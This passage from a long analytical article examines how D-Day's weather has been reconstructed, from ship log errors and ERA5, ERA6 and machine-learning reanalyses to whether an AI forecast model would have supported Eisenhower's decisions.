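Given this disagreement, the system relied on one ship, the battleship HMS *Anson*, and raised its pressure reading before using it. Readings from the nearby naval air station at Hatston provide a check because they were in none of the databases. Hatston reported 1001.5 hPa at 13 UTC and the pressure had risen 5.9 hPa in three hours, so it was about 995.6 hPa at 10 UTC.

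| Pressure at 10 UTC on 6 June | hPa |
|---|---|
| *Striker*, in the database | 985.3 |
| *Striker*, in the log | 989.5 |
| Hatston, from its 13 UTC report | 995.6 |
| Middle value of the thirteen logs | 996.3 |
| *Anson*, in the log | 996.8 |
| *Anson*, after correction | 1000.5 |
| *Howe*, the highest reading | 1009.3 |

*Anson*'s original reading was about 1 hPa above Hatston's, and the correction increased the difference to about 5 hPa. Using the median of the thirteen values would have worked better. ECMWF found the problem while investigating why its pressure was too high in the north that morning.

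Orkney is about 1,050 kilometres north of the beaches, but pressure differences over such distances drive the wind. Above the layer where friction slows the air, the speed is roughly

$$V=\frac{1}{\rho f}\,\frac{\Delta p}{\Delta y}$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of air, about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, and $\Delta p$ is the pressure difference over a distance $\Delta y$. The factor $f$ represents the effect of the Earth's rotation and is about $1.18\times10^{-4}$ per second at the latitude of northern England. If the 5 hPa error faded evenly to nothing at the beaches, the westerly wind in between would be too weak by

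$$\frac{500}{1.2\times1.18\times10^{-4}\times1{,}050{,}000}\approx3.4\ \text{m/s}$$

This is about 6.5 knots, enough to turn a Force 4 wind into a Force 3. The real effect on the Channel was probably much smaller, because readings further south would have limited most of the error to the north.

Some ships' positions are also wrong in the database. The log of HMS *Frobisher* gives its latitude on the evening of 8 June as 49°26′ N, but someone transcribed this as 48°26′ N. This put the cruiser 111 kilometres too far south, so its recorded track runs overland into Normandy. The error affected about a day of readings, starting late on 7 June, so it did not alter the reconstruction of the landings.

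A similar error affected the data for D-Day itself. On 6 June, the cruiser HMS *Argonaut* was shelling the coast in support of the landings on Gold beach. The database puts some of its readings from that day at exactly 49° N on the Greenwich meridian, which is inland and about 70 kilometres from the bombarding position recorded in its log.

On a 125-kilometre grid, an error of this size has a limited effect, especially where other ships nearby have correct positions. On a finer grid, the same error can create a weather feature that never existed. ECMWF first tried to reconstruct the period on a 16-kilometre grid and found many more unrealistic small-scale features than in its modern analyses. It suspected that wrong ship positions and conflicting barometer readings were the cause. In the end it blended the observations on the coarse grid and used the finer grid only for short forecasts.

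If Hawkins's team used a finer grid for its "new reanalysis" than earlier studies did, the pictures may show smaller gaps in the cloud, but those gaps are also the features that a bad reading could most easily create or move. The team may have corrected the readings first. ECMWF had already identified the mistakes in the positions of *Frobisher* and *Argonaut*.

### How uncertain is the cloud?

In 2014, ECMWF warned that cloud was still difficult in some kinds of weather, and "yet more of a problem" with the observations of 1944. The warning applied to its own cloud maps, which are probably the closest published equivalent to the August pictures.

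ERA5's ensemble could show where the problem is worst. ECMWF provides its ten versions at three-hour intervals, according to the Climate Data Guide, but neither the August release nor Hersbach's account of ERA5's early years gives the spread among them for 6 June.

The spread in cloud would be much more useful than the spread in pressure, because cloud is very sensitive to humidity. In the American reanalysis, the air over the Channel became drier overall on 6 June, but Welker and colleagues found that the humidity about 1,500 metres up still allowed for low cloud over the beaches.

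Even a small spread would not rule out errors from misplaced ships, because ECMWF varied the values of the readings but not their positions. If *Argonaut* is still inland in the data, every version contains that error.

### What old paper records can add

Hawkins, Brohan and colleagues (2023) had already shown, in *Rescuing historical weather observations improves quantification of severe windstorm risks*, how much recovered records can improve a reconstruction. They studied a storm that crossed Ireland and Britain on 26 and 27 February 1903, now called Storm Ulysses because James Joyce's novel mentions the trees it blew down in Dublin.

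The study compared three reconstructions, each with 80 parallel versions. The first was the existing Twentieth Century Reanalysis, which had no pressure readings from England or Wales for the morning of 27 February. The second added readings from 89 locations, 60 of them in Britain and Ireland. Most came from projects in which thousands of volunteers transcribed old weather records. The third used the same readings with a slightly improved assimilation method.

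In all three, the lowest pressure was about 960 hPa on average across the versions. The uncertainty fell from 9 hPa to 5 with the new readings, and to 3 with the improved method. The highest winds became 15 to 20 per cent stronger. Wind damage rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed, so this means between

$$1.15^3\approx1.5\quad\text{and}\quad1.2^3\approx1.7$$

times as much damage.

The winds had been too weak partly because of averaging. With so few readings, the 80 versions of the original put the centre of the storm in different places, so averaging their maps produced a broad, shallow low with a minimum of 967 hPa. The lows in the individual versions were deeper.

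A smaller spread shows only that the versions agree with one another, so the researchers also needed outside evidence. Brohan describes a test in *Weather rescue*. At each location with new readings, he compared the observations with a reconstruction that used all the new readings except those from that location.

The summit of Ben Nevis was a harder test. Observers there recorded winds equivalent to about 45 metres per second in the early hours of 27 February. For 03 UTC, the original reanalysis gave a range of 11 to 40 metres per second at about that height, and the improved one gave 28 to 38. Adding the new readings ruled out the implausibly light winds, but the whole range was still too low. The model's grid was too coarse to represent the mountain, so Hawkins and colleagues put more weight on the timing, which matched well.

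The gain for D-Day would probably be smaller over Britain, where the databases for 1944 already contain many readings. Northern France in 1944 is more like England in 1903, because readings are missing from the databases. German forecasters had plenty of reports from occupied Europe, so the German daily weather reports may well contain the missing French readings. Digitising these reports would be one of the best ways to improve the reconstructed cloud inland.

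Researchers on the AI forecast study have already digitised one set of weather logs from the path of the D-Day storm, according to the University of Reading. The logs are from the Faroe Islands and were recently found in a Met Office archive. They indicate that the storm may have been slightly stronger than current reconstructions show, though the university gives no figure.

ECMWF's 2014 version also showed pressure that was too high over the North Sea on 6 June. Stagg noted that as the depression crossed northern Scotland on the night of 4 June, pressure fell to 976.8 hPa, the lowest June value recorded in the British Isles in the twentieth century up to then. In 2014, ECMWF still described reproducing such extremes as a goal for future reanalyses.

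A stronger storm would usually bring stronger winds to its south, so the reconstructed wind over the Channel could be slightly too light. The Faroe logs provide much less information about the cloud over Normandy, more than 1,400 kilometres away.

### Will ERA6 reach 1944?

ECMWF has not promised that ERA6 will cover June 1944. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, give its period as "at least 1950 onwards", and an ECMWF (2025) presentation gave 1950 to about 2035. ECMWF released a preliminary version of ERA5 back to 1950 before extending it to 1940, so it could later extend ERA6 further back as well.

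ECMWF is producing ERA6 in ten-year blocks, each taking slightly more than a year. When Hersbach and colleagues wrote their article in August 2026, the blocks starting in 2007 and 2017 were running, and the 1987 and 1997 blocks were due to follow within months. If the pattern continues, the block that includes 1950 would start in 1947, so June 1944 would need an earlier block.

The August pictures therefore probably did not come from ERA6's main production. But the team could have run the new system separately for a few days of June 1944, much as ECMWF reused the ERA-40 system in 2004. That would fit Hawkins's description of "a new reanalysis for D-Day", though the team has published nothing that confirms it.

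ERA6 has a 14-kilometre grid, less than half the spacing of ERA5's. It also has a better treatment of cloud droplets that stay liquid below freezing and uses corrected balloon records. An early test used Storm Egon, which crossed the Channel in January 2017. The highest measured gust was 40.6 metres per second, while ERA6 gave a maximum of 38.7 and ERA5 gave 32.7.

Such a large improvement is less likely for 1944. The reconstruction of Egon could use modern satellite data, and most of the new observations that Hersbach and colleagues list for ERA6 also come from satellites. The 14-kilometre grid is even finer than the one on which ECMWF had trouble with the wartime readings in 2014. For D-Day, the corrected balloon records and newly shared surface readings would probably help more, if any of them date from June 1944.

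### Could machine learning do better?

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5 and may therefore reproduce its errors. ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* describes a prototype called AIFS-DOP that learns from observations alone. It estimates the weather at a given moment from the previous 30 hours of observations, on a global grid of about 112 kilometres. It produced a six-hourly record of 1981 to 2022 in one working day.

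ECMWF compared this record with observations that neither AIFS-DOP nor ERA5 had used. The record's errors in upper-level wind were close to ERA5's at the same resolution. It also reproduced the large-scale structure of the Great Storm of 1987 over southern England and northern France. But some features of the historical storms ECMWF examined were weaker or smoother than in ERA5, and humidity was too high in some very dry parts of the atmosphere.

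AIFS-DOP could not be expected to work on the observations of 1944 without adjustment, because it learned from a mixture of conventional and satellite data, and there were no satellite data in 1944. *GraphDOP* (2024), which covers an earlier version of the approach, describes how such models learn to relate satellite measurements of radiation to physical quantities such as temperature and wind. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) lists sparse coverage and changes in the observing network among the main difficulties for models of this kind, and removing all satellite data is a very large change.

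The 30-hour limit would also be a handicap. A conventional reanalysis of 6 June can still benefit from a balloon reading taken over North America on 3 June, but AIFS-DOP would no longer use it.

Researchers could train a version of the model for the 1940s using data from recent years. They would remove all the satellite data from the input and thin out the remaining readings to resemble the coverage of 1944. The model would still have to predict the satellite measurements during training, so it could learn what cloud and humidity usually accompany a given pattern of surface readings. Its estimate of the cloud on D-Day would still be an informed guess, like the physical model's, but it would be based on decades of observations.

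Hakim, Whitaker and colleagues (2026), in *Long-window 4DVar for reanalysis using a differentiable weather model*, took a different approach that looks better suited to wartime data. They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that is partly physics and partly machine learning, and gave it only surface pressure. Their method looks for the starting state whose forecast best fits all the pressure readings over the next several days, by minimising

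$$J=\sum_k\left(y_k-H(x_k)\right)^{T}R_k^{-1}\left(y_k-H(x_k)\right)+P$$

As in ERA5's cost function, $y_k$ stands for the readings at time $k$, $H(x_k)$ for the model's version of them and $R_k$ for their expected errors. $P$ is a penalty for sudden, unrealistic changes at the start. The method has no term that keeps the estimated starting state close to an earlier forecast. Over a long enough period, few starting states could produce the right pressures everywhere, so the readings and the model's physics can together largely determine that state.

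The computer runs the model forward, works out how each starting value should change to improve the fit, and repeats this 50 times. It then moves on six hours and begins again. Hakim and colleagues tested windows of two to seven days on the first three months of 2015, and four days worked best. They compared the results with ERA5 using the height at which the pressure is 500 hPa. One day into the window, the typical error was 10.7 metres, compared with 23.9 metres for the latest version of the Twentieth Century Reanalysis, which used the same readings. Part of the advantage came from readings taken later, and the error rose to 14.7 metres at the end of the window, where there were no later readings to use.

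Later weather readings exist for D-Day, so a historian's reconstruction could use them. The best estimate for noon on 6 June might come from readings taken between noon on 5 June and 9 June.

There are reasons to expect a smaller gain in 1944, though. Hakim and colleagues had 6,000 to 12,000 pressure readings every three hours, or 48,000 to 96,000 a day, whereas ERA5 had about 17,000 observations of all kinds a day in 1940. Their test also measured success by how close the results were to ERA5. Because NeuralGCM was trained on reanalysis data, that comparison might not reveal errors the two share.

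Wartime readings are also less accurate. Hakim and colleagues assumed a typical error of 1.6 hPa for readings at sea. The pressures in the thirteen logs from Scapa Flow have a standard deviation of about 5 hPa, more than three times as large. A reading's weight falls with the square of its error, so readings that poor should count for only about a tenth as much. Scapa Flow may be an unusually bad case, but the assumed errors would need checking before anyone used the method for June 1944.

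The model's grid spacing is 2.8 degrees, or about 310 kilometres from north to south, which is wider than the Channel between the Isle of Wight and Normandy. The method left moisture and cloud to the model instead of adjusting them directly, and the model still reproduced most of the large-scale pattern of water vapour in ERA5. A version for 1944 might therefore improve the position and strength of the storm, but it would need a much finer grid to show a break in the cloud over the beaches. Hakim and colleagues could find out how much of their advantage would remain by deleting most of their 2015 readings to match the coverage of June 1944 and repeating the test.

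## Did a small break in the cloud decide the landings?

In the University of Reading's release, Hawkins said that a day earlier, or "a few hours either way", the weather could have stopped the invasion and changed the outcome of the war. He also said that a great deal depended on a small break in the cloud. Both claims supported the conclusion that the images show "just how narrow the margin was between success and failure".

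The timing claim is fairly easy to check, because weather records exist for the other possible dates. Checking the claim about cause means separating the effects of cloud from those of wind and waves.

The table compares the dates. The wave heights come from the 2014 reconstruction by ECMWF and are for the largest waves.

| Date | Forecast | Actual wind | Largest waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Stormy | West-south-west, Force 5 easing to 4 | 3–4 m in the Channel overnight, mostly 2–3 m by day |
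| 6 June | Marginal | North-west, Force 4–5 | Above 2 m in mid-Channel |
| 7 June | West or south-west, strong at times | Northerly and weaker | Below 2 m in mid-Channel, under 1 m by late evening |
| 19–22 June | Calm | North-east, Force 6–7 | Up to 5 m off the eastern beaches |

### A day earlier

A landing on 5 June would have put the fleet in mid-Channel on the worst night of the week, in waves of up to 3 or 4 metres (10 to 13 feet). Stagg's later report to Eisenhower recorded several layers of cloud covering the whole sky in the early hours, and ECMWF's reconstruction also shows an overcast Channel.

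The experience of the ships that sailed on 5 June for the next day's landing gives some idea of what the fleet would have faced. The first landing craft left Portsmouth at 9 am, and according to the U.S. Naval Institute, some had great difficulty in the rough sea and strong tide. Strong winds at the entrance to Portland Harbour delayed one Omaha convoy. By then, the waves were already lower than they had been overnight.

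Accounts of the wind on 5 June differ. Stagg's report gives Force 5, Johannessen remembered Force 6 to 7 in the Channel, and Welker and colleagues describe gale-force winds (Force 8 or higher) driving large waves onto the Normandy beaches. The wind probably varied along the Channel, but even Force 5 was above the navy's limit of Force 4 at sea.

Conditions at the beaches are harder to judge, because the fleet was not there to record them. The Cotentin peninsula would have given some shelter from a west-south-westerly wind. Bates's section forecast waves of 5 to 6 feet off the French coast that day, falling to 3 to 4 feet, the height troops met off Omaha on 6 June. This makes Krick's argument that a landing on 5 June could have succeeded somewhat plausible. But the landing craft would first have had to survive the crossing, and the bombers and paratroops would have had to operate through solid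 overcast. The historian Fleming thinks the result would have been a disaster. Heavy losses seem very likely, so this part of Hawkins's claim is well supported.

### A few hours either way

The landing could not have moved by several hours, because the tide and the daylight fixed its time. A US Army history of Omaha, hosted on ibiblio, puts low water at 5.25 am, sunrise at 5.58, the first landings at 6.30 and high water at 11.00, all by the troops' clocks. Hawkins's "few hours" therefore makes more sense as a question about what would have happened if the same weather had arrived a little earlier or later.

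Moving the weather by three hours in either direction would hardly have changed the wind the troops met, which was as strong off Omaha at 6 pm as at 3 am. The cold front had cleared the Channel on the morning of 5 June, almost a day before the landings, so even if it had passed slightly later, it would have been well clear by the time the troops landed.

The cloud was more sensitive to timing because it was clearing during the day. If the weather had arrived several hours earlier, the bombers might have seen their targets, and if it had arrived later, the paratroops would probably have met more cloud.

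A delay in the storm would have mattered most for the crossing. If the storm had come six hours later, the first convoys would have left Portsmouth in seas close to those overnight. This is the best argument for Hawkins's "few hours", but it isn't conclusive. The largest waves rose above 3 metres again on the afternoon of 5 June, when many ships were already at sea, and the invasion still went ahead.

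### The next two days

The sea on 7 June was no worse than on D-Day and soon became much calmer. The army history on ibiblio says the rough conditions off Omaha lasted well into the day, so a dawn landing might not have been much easier. According to Bates, by noon the wind had dropped to 10 knots or less and the waves to 2–3 feet.

Stagg had expected westerly or south-westerly winds, strong at times, on 7 and 8 June. ECMWF's reconstruction instead shows weaker, northerly winds on 7 June. On 8 June the wind stayed light off Normandy, although on the English side it strengthened and cloud built up later in the day. The calmer weather helped the Allies bring in reinforcements.

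The wind, sea and tide would therefore have allowed a postponement of one more day, to 7 June, so the period of usable weather was longer than Hawkins's claim suggests. Eisenhower could not have known this, because his forecast was for worse weather. Some of the ships already at sea would also have had trouble with fuel if he had waited.

### The storm of 19 to 22 June

The next suitable tides began on 19 June. Two days before, a ridge of high pressure covered almost all of the British Isles, and all three forecasting teams expected calm weather. John Fleming, the naval commander-in-chief's meteorologist, made a similar forecast, so the navy sent out a convoy of about 100 tugs with heavy equipment on 18 June, but a storm wrecked it.

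Stagg wrote that two unexpected things had happened: a cold front had moved rapidly south-east from Iceland, with high pressure building behind it, and a depression that had formed over the Mediterranean had spread north across France and deepened. Air circulates clockwise around high pressure and anticlockwise around a depression, so a high near Ireland and a low over France produce a north-easterly wind in the Channel. Bates says the wind came from the north-west, but he puts the high and the low in these same positions, so ECMWF's north-easterly must be right.

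The wind blew at Force 6 or more from 19 to 22 June and reached almost 15 metres per second (Force 7) on the evening of 20 June. The significant wave height off Normandy stayed above 1.5 metres for three days. ECMWF calculated maximum waves of 4 metres close to Omaha, and the cruiser USS *Augusta* reported 12 feet (3.7 metres).

The Allies were just finishing two artificial harbours, known as Mulberries, when the storm arrived. The chief designer had assumed they could withstand a Force 6 wind. At Omaha, floating steel breakwaters broke loose and damaged 21 of the 31 concrete caissons beyond repair, while drifting landing craft buckled the floating roadways. About 800 landing craft collided or ran aground. Eisenhower agreed on 2 July to abandon the Omaha harbour.

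The British harbour at Arromanches survived. In a later study that used a wave model designed for shallow water, the waves there were lower than at Omaha. Jean-Raymond Bidlot, an ECMWF scientist who worked on the study, attributes this to the angle of the waves and to underwater banks just north-east of the harbour, which absorbed or diverted some of the waves' energy.

Hogben believed that the forecasters would have recommended a landing on 19 June, and that it would have been a disaster. The first troops might have got ashore, since the highest waves came later, but the greater danger was that they would then have been cut off. Bates compared wave heights with the cargo landed at Omaha that summer and found that unloading slowed once waves exceeded 2 feet and fell to about 10 per cent of the normal rate at 6 feet. Troops landing on 19 June would have had almost none of the supplies and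 reinforcements that the army that landed on 6 June had built up over two weeks.

This is the strongest evidence that the choice of 6 June mattered. But avoiding the storm was luck, because nobody had predicted it.

In ECMWF's reconstruction of the storm, the cloud over the Channel came and went while the gale continued. A satellite-style image could therefore have shown clear sky over a sea too rough for landing craft.

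### What cloud did to the bombing and the parachute drops

The Eighth Air Force planned to send about 1,200 heavy bombers against 45 coastal installations shortly before the landings, according to the Center for Air Force History's *Sunday Punch in Normandy* (1992), a reprint of a wartime report. The targets covered every landing beach except Utah. To protect the troops, the last bombs were to fall five minutes before the first landing.

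At Omaha, cloud forced the crews to aim by instruments. This was less accurate, so they delayed releasing their bombs by up to 30 seconds to avoid hitting the landing craft. At an assumed speed of 200 miles an hour, the longest delay would have carried the bombs another

$$200\times\frac{30}{3600}\approx1.7\ \text{miles}$$

Of the 446 bombers sent to Omaha, 329 attacked and dropped more than 13,000 bombs. The bombs fell between a few hundred yards and three miles inland, and the troops found the beach unscarred. An after-action report in D-Day Overlord's *Omaha Beach* describes a low cloud ceiling in the hours before the assault and records no sign that aircraft had bombed the beach defences.

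The break in the cloud therefore came too late for the bombers at Omaha. A small gap at dawn probably wouldn't have helped, because commanders had to decide the night before whether to delay the bomb release. The plan might have failed even under a clear sky. The air force report, discussing attacks on coastal installations in the days before the landings, said direct hits were very unlikely and the concrete was thick enough to survive most of them.

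Cloud over the French coast also broke up the transports' formations and scattered the airborne troops. A rough calculation suggests that cloud could do more harm than the wind. A man who jumps from 600 feet and falls at 20 feet per second lands in 30 seconds, and a 15-knot wind carries him about 250 yards in that time. An aircraft flying at 120 miles an hour covers two miles in a minute, so a pilot who recognises the drop zone a minute late would drop his men about two miles past it.

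The partial clearance still helped. Hogben wrote that it let the moon guide the parachutists, and Welker and colleagues found that visibility near the ground had improved along the coast. Fighters patrolled at three levels between 5,000 and 32,000 feet. Visibility off Omaha was 10 miles, which would have helped the ships' gunners until smoke and dust hid the shore.

### What wind and waves did to the landing craft

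Most of the soldiers in the small landing craft off Omaha were soaked and seasick before they landed. Many had to bail with their helmets because the pumps could not keep up. About 180 to 200 craft carried the two assault regiments, and the sea is known to have swamped ten of those carrying infantry, or roughly 5 per cent. Ships and other craft rescued nearly all the men from these ten, some after hours in the water.

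The amphibious tanks did much worse. They floated inside canvas screens and had propellers, but their limit was waves of 1 foot. Bates's figures show what happened when crews launched them in higher seas:

| Beach | Distance offshore | Waves | Launched | Reached the beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | 2.2 miles | Under 2 ft | 24 | 24 |
| Utah | 0.6 miles | 2 ft | 28 | 27 |
| Gold and Juno | 0.4 miles | 3 ft | 58 | 42 |
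| Omaha | 3.5 miles | 3–4 ft | 29 | 2 |

Wave height seems to have mattered more than distance. The tanks at Sword all arrived, although they had to travel more than five times as far as those at Gold and Juno. Enemy fire may have destroyed some of the missing tanks at Gold and Juno, but the sea sank 27 at Omaha.

Those losses were avoidable. On the other half of Omaha, in the same weather, the officers in charge of another 32 amphibious tanks decided on the spot that the sea was too rough and had the landing craft carry the tanks to the beach, with very different results.

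According to the army history, all these difficulties were minor compared with navigation. Most of the landing craft in the first hour came ashore east of their targets, some by a thousand yards or more, so units faced defences they had not studied. A tidal current of up to 2.7 knots ran eastward along the coast. The planners knew about it, but the wind may have strengthened it, and smoke and mist hid the landmarks that would have shown the crews they were off course.

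Persson adds that the onshore wind piled water up on the beaches. In a passage that appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The D-Day weather forecast was flawed, but the Allies won* (2024), he wrote that "the advantage of invading at low tide was lost". A simple estimate of how far a steady wind raises the sea is

$$\Delta h=\frac{\tau L}{\rho g d}$$

Here $\tau$ is the drag of the wind on the water, about 0.09 newtons per square metre for a 15-knot wind. $L$ is the distance over which the wind blows, $d$ is the depth of the water, $\rho$ is its density and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For 100 kilometres of water 30 metres deep, the rise is only about 3 centimetres. Breaking waves would have added more at the shore, but probably not several feet.

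The ordinary tide was a much larger problem. Bates gives a range of 21 feet for spring tides at the artificial harbours. If the range at Omaha was similar, the water rose by nearly 4 feet an hour, and the engineers had only half an hour to clear the obstacles. Half of their 16 teams arrived at least ten minutes late, partly because of delays in loading at sea. The engineers opened six complete gaps and three partial ones. The weather was one reason they missed the low tide, mainly, it seems, because it made them late.

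### Was the forecast right for the wrong reasons?

Stagg's forecasters expected the depression near Scotland to move away to the north-east and a ridge of high pressure to bring a quieter interval before the next depression arrived. Persson argues that any such interval came about differently. According to the American Meteorological Society's summary, the ridge did not develop and the old depression lingered. The cloud lifted and visibility improved, but Persson wrote that "there was no respite with the wind", which stayed at Force 4 to 5.

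The movement of the depression supports him. ECMWF's reconstruction shows it moving south over the North Sea, which none of the forecasts in Stagg's book included. Mass reports the same movement in ERA5. The two reconstructions share many observations, so they are not fully independent, but the British chart for the morning of 6 June also places the depression over the North Sea. The low pressure there kept the north-westerly wind blowing onto the beaches.

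Mass thinks Krick was right that a change in the weather pattern would push the depression south. The American Meteorological Society also credits the analogue method with identifying the shift to large waves in the flow. But Krick had wanted the landings to take place on 5 June, which was probably the wrong day.

In the Met Office's more favourable account, Allied observations let the forecasters see the ridge that would bring better weather on 6 June. This explains why they expected an improvement, but it doesn't answer Persson's point that the ridge they expected did not arrive.

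The forecast's numbers were better than the reasoning behind them. The National WWII Museum gives Stagg's final wind forecast as 15 to 18 miles an hour. Bates put the wind off Omaha at 12 to 18 knots (14 to 21 miles an hour), which is at most slightly stronger than forecast. The waves there were about a foot higher than the 2 to 3 feet that Bates's section had predicted for the south-western part of the bay. These errors were small for a 1944 forecast, but an extra foot of wave height mattered a great deal to an amphibious tank.

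Stagg's advice about both 5 and 6 June was also reasonable, given what he knew at the time. He advised postponement while the weather in southern England was still fine, and the storm of 5 June proved him right. For 6 June he forecast an improvement but not good weather. Arthur Tedder, Eisenhower's deputy, asked how confident he was in a forecast, so the commanders were considering the uncertainty too.

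Luck still played a large part. The forecasters were wrong about 7 and 8 June and badly wrong about 19 June, for which they had predicted calm only two days earlier. The depression's southward movement made the landing harder but also brought lighter winds over the next two days. Stagg concluded that the Allies had benefited overall.

Persson's argument partly supports Hawkins. If the wind on 6 June was not much lighter than on 5 June, the clearer sky was one of the main improvements. But the waves had fallen too, from a maximum of 3 to 4 metres in the Channel overnight to a little over 2 metres in mid-Channel. Calmer water mattered more to the landing craft than a break in the cloud.

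### From the weather to the outcome of the war

Weather and military records can show that the weather was worse on 5 June than on 6 June and how many tanks sank, but they cannot show how bad the weather or the losses would have had to be for the invasion to fail. At Omaha, the troops held the beach despite many of the failures that planners feared from bad weather, including inaccurate bombing, lost tanks and scattered landings.

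The Allies also lost boats in the surf when they landed near Casablanca, but they still took the city, so such losses do not necessarily mean defeat. But the French forces there soon stopped fighting, which the Allies could not expect of the Germans in Normandy.

To estimate the chance of failure on 5 June, historians would need to work out how many craft would have sunk, how many the Allies could have lost and still succeeded, and how quickly the Germans would have counter-attacked. The outcome of the war is even harder to predict, because it would also have depended on whether the Allies could have tried again and on the fighting in eastern Europe.

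Better weather could also have worked against the Allies. A calm, clear night would have suited the paratroops and the landing craft, but it would have let German reconnaissance aircraft fly, giving the Germans a better chance of finding the fleet before it reached Normandy.

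## Could an AI weather model have made the D-Day forecast?

The AI model in the University of Reading's study would have supported both of Eisenhower's decisions, to postpone the landing planned for 5 June and to go ahead on 6 June. But it predicted calmer and clearer weather for 6 June than occurred, much as the forecasters did in 1944.

The study is *Pressure: reimagining the D-Day forecast through machine learning*, by Andrew Charlton-Perez and six co-authors. According to the University of Reading, they produced 50 AI forecasts of the storm and examined the predictions for the two days. They then checked the results against records from the Copernicus Climate Change Service, probably ERA5, and the newly found logs from the Faroe Islands.

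The university's announcement doesn't name the model or give the years of data it was trained on. It also leaves out when the forecasts started, what data they started from and what wind speed was used as the limit for landing craft. Each of these affects how much the results prove.

### How a model learns to forecast

A conventional weather model calculates future weather from the equations of physics, while an AI weather model learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is an example of an AI model, though the D-Day researchers may have used a different one.

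Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, explain how ECMWF trained it. The model takes the weather now and six hours ago and predicts the weather six hours ahead:

$$\hat x_{t+6}=F_\theta(x_t,\,x_{t-6})$$

Here $x$ is the list of values at every grid point, the hat marks a prediction, $F$ is the neural network and $\theta$ is its large set of adjustable numbers. During training, the computer compares each prediction with the ERA5 values for that time and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average squared error. ECMWF repeated this 260,000 times on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022, using 16 examples each time.

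To forecast further ahead, the computer feeds the model's output back in as input, so a 60-hour forecast takes ten steps. Errors in one step carry over into the next. ECMWF therefore gave the model a second round of training on its own output, starting with a single step and working up to twelve.

This training doesn't guarantee that the results obey the laws of physics. Some AI models can predict negative rainfall, for example, but AIFS has a final layer that prevents this.

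Many AI weather models don't forecast cloud. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) describes one with 82 variables, mostly wind, temperature, humidity and similar quantities at 13 levels, none of them cloud. AIFS began forecasting cloud cover only in 2025. Since the D-Day researchers reported how clear the sky was, they must have either used a model that forecasts cloud or estimated cloud from other variables such as humidity.

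The training years matter because data from the 1940s would include the D-Day storm. Most AI weather models are trained on data from 1979 onwards. If the researchers used one of these, its training data did not include June 1944, and the test was fair in that respect.

### Why make 50 forecasts?

Training a model to reduce its squared error encourages it to blur the weather. For example, one of two towns might be about to get a wind of 20 metres per second and the other a wind of 10, with each town equally likely to get the stronger wind. A model that picks one town for the stronger wind is right half the time and wrong by 10 at both towns the other half, so its average squared error is 50. A model that predicts 15 for both towns is always wrong by 5 at each, so its squared error is only 25. Training therefore favours the forecast of 15 for both towns, even though that outcome is impossible.

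One remedy is to train the model to produce several different forecasts. ECMWF does this in AIFS ENS, its ensemble version, by adding random noise inside the network. Each set of random numbers gives a different forecast, and ECMWF currently runs 50 forecasts plus a control.

ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* shows that training scores two forecasts at a time, using a measure called the continuous ranked probability score. For two forecasts $x_1$ and $x_2$ and an outcome $y$, a common version is

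$$\tfrac12\left(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\right)-\tfrac12\,|x_1-x_2|$$

Lower scores are better. The first part penalises error, and the second rewards forecasts that differ from each other. In the example, two forecasts of 15 for town A always score 5. Two forecasts that each pick 10 or 20 at random score 2.5 on average, so the model learns to give distinct possibilities instead of their average.

Getting a probability from an ensemble is then mostly a matter of counting. The D-Day study's 30 per cent chance of too much wind presumably means that the wind exceeded the limit in 15 of the 50 forecasts. With so few forecasts, the typical sampling error is

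$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{50}}\approx0.065$$

or 6.5 percentage points. Another 50 forecasts from the same model could easily have given 24 or 36 per cent. This doesn't include any error that all 50 forecasts share.

The percentage also depends on the place and time it covers. The wind is more likely to exceed the limit somewhere along the coast at some time during the day than at Omaha at 6.30 am. The university doesn't specify which probability the researchers calculated.

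### What the model predicted

For 5 June, the model put the storm in the right place and predicted poor weather over Normandy. Charlton-Perez said the forecast showed enough risk of dangerous winds to justify waiting a day, although the university gives no percentage for that risk.

For 6 June, the model predicted that the storm would leave towards Norway much faster than it did. As a result, its forecast for the Channel was too calm and the sky too clear.

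Like this model, Stagg's forecasters wrongly predicted that the depression would move away to the north-east instead of south over the North Sea.

The university describes the 30 per cent figure as "a real risk hidden behind its reassuring overall picture". The risk would be hidden only from someone who looked at an average of the 50 forecasts instead of counting them. The wind off Omaha probably exceeded the navy's limit of Force 4 at times on 6 June. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, because events with a 30 per cent chance should happen three times in ten. To test the figure, the researchers would need many days on which the model gave about the same probability.

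Would a 30 per cent risk have been too high? A standard way to think about this compares the cost of waiting, $C$, with the extra loss from landing in too much wind, $L$. If the probability of too much wind is $p$, waiting is worthwhile when

$$pL>C$$

Postponing the landing from 5 June was fairly safe, because two suitable days remained. Postponing it from 6 June would have been much riskier, because only one remained and Stagg expected it to be windy. The same 30 per cent could therefore have justified a postponement from 5 June but not from 6 June.

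So the AI forecast would probably have led to the same two decisions, but it might have changed how commanders prepared. Officers who expected a calm sea might have launched more of the amphibious tanks far offshore, where the waves sank most of those launched there.

### The physics-based forecasts of 2014

ECMWF had already tried something similar with a conventional model as part of its 2014 study. It ran forecasts for noon UTC on both days:

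| Forecast for | Hours ahead | Started at 00 UTC on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 84 | 2 June | Storm too weak, Channel too calm |
| 5 June | 60 | 3 June | Storm captured, but moving slightly too slowly |
| 5 June | 36 | 4 June | Storm captured |
| 6 June | 84 | 3 June | Main pattern right, North Sea depression too deep |
| 6 June | 60 | 4 June | Channel weather roughly as it happened |
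| 6 June | 36 | 5 June | Channel weather roughly as it happened |

The 84-hour forecasts would have misled the planners about both days, encouraging a landing on 5 June and casting doubt on 6 June. The error about 5 June would also have come at a bad time, because the planners intended to use advice given three days ahead to make the initial decision to go.

The 60-hour forecasts are the most relevant to Eisenhower's final decisions. He made both decisions at about 02 UTC, and the 36-hour forecasts depended on readings taken up to seven hours later. The 60-hour forecasts could have been ready in time, and they were good for both days.

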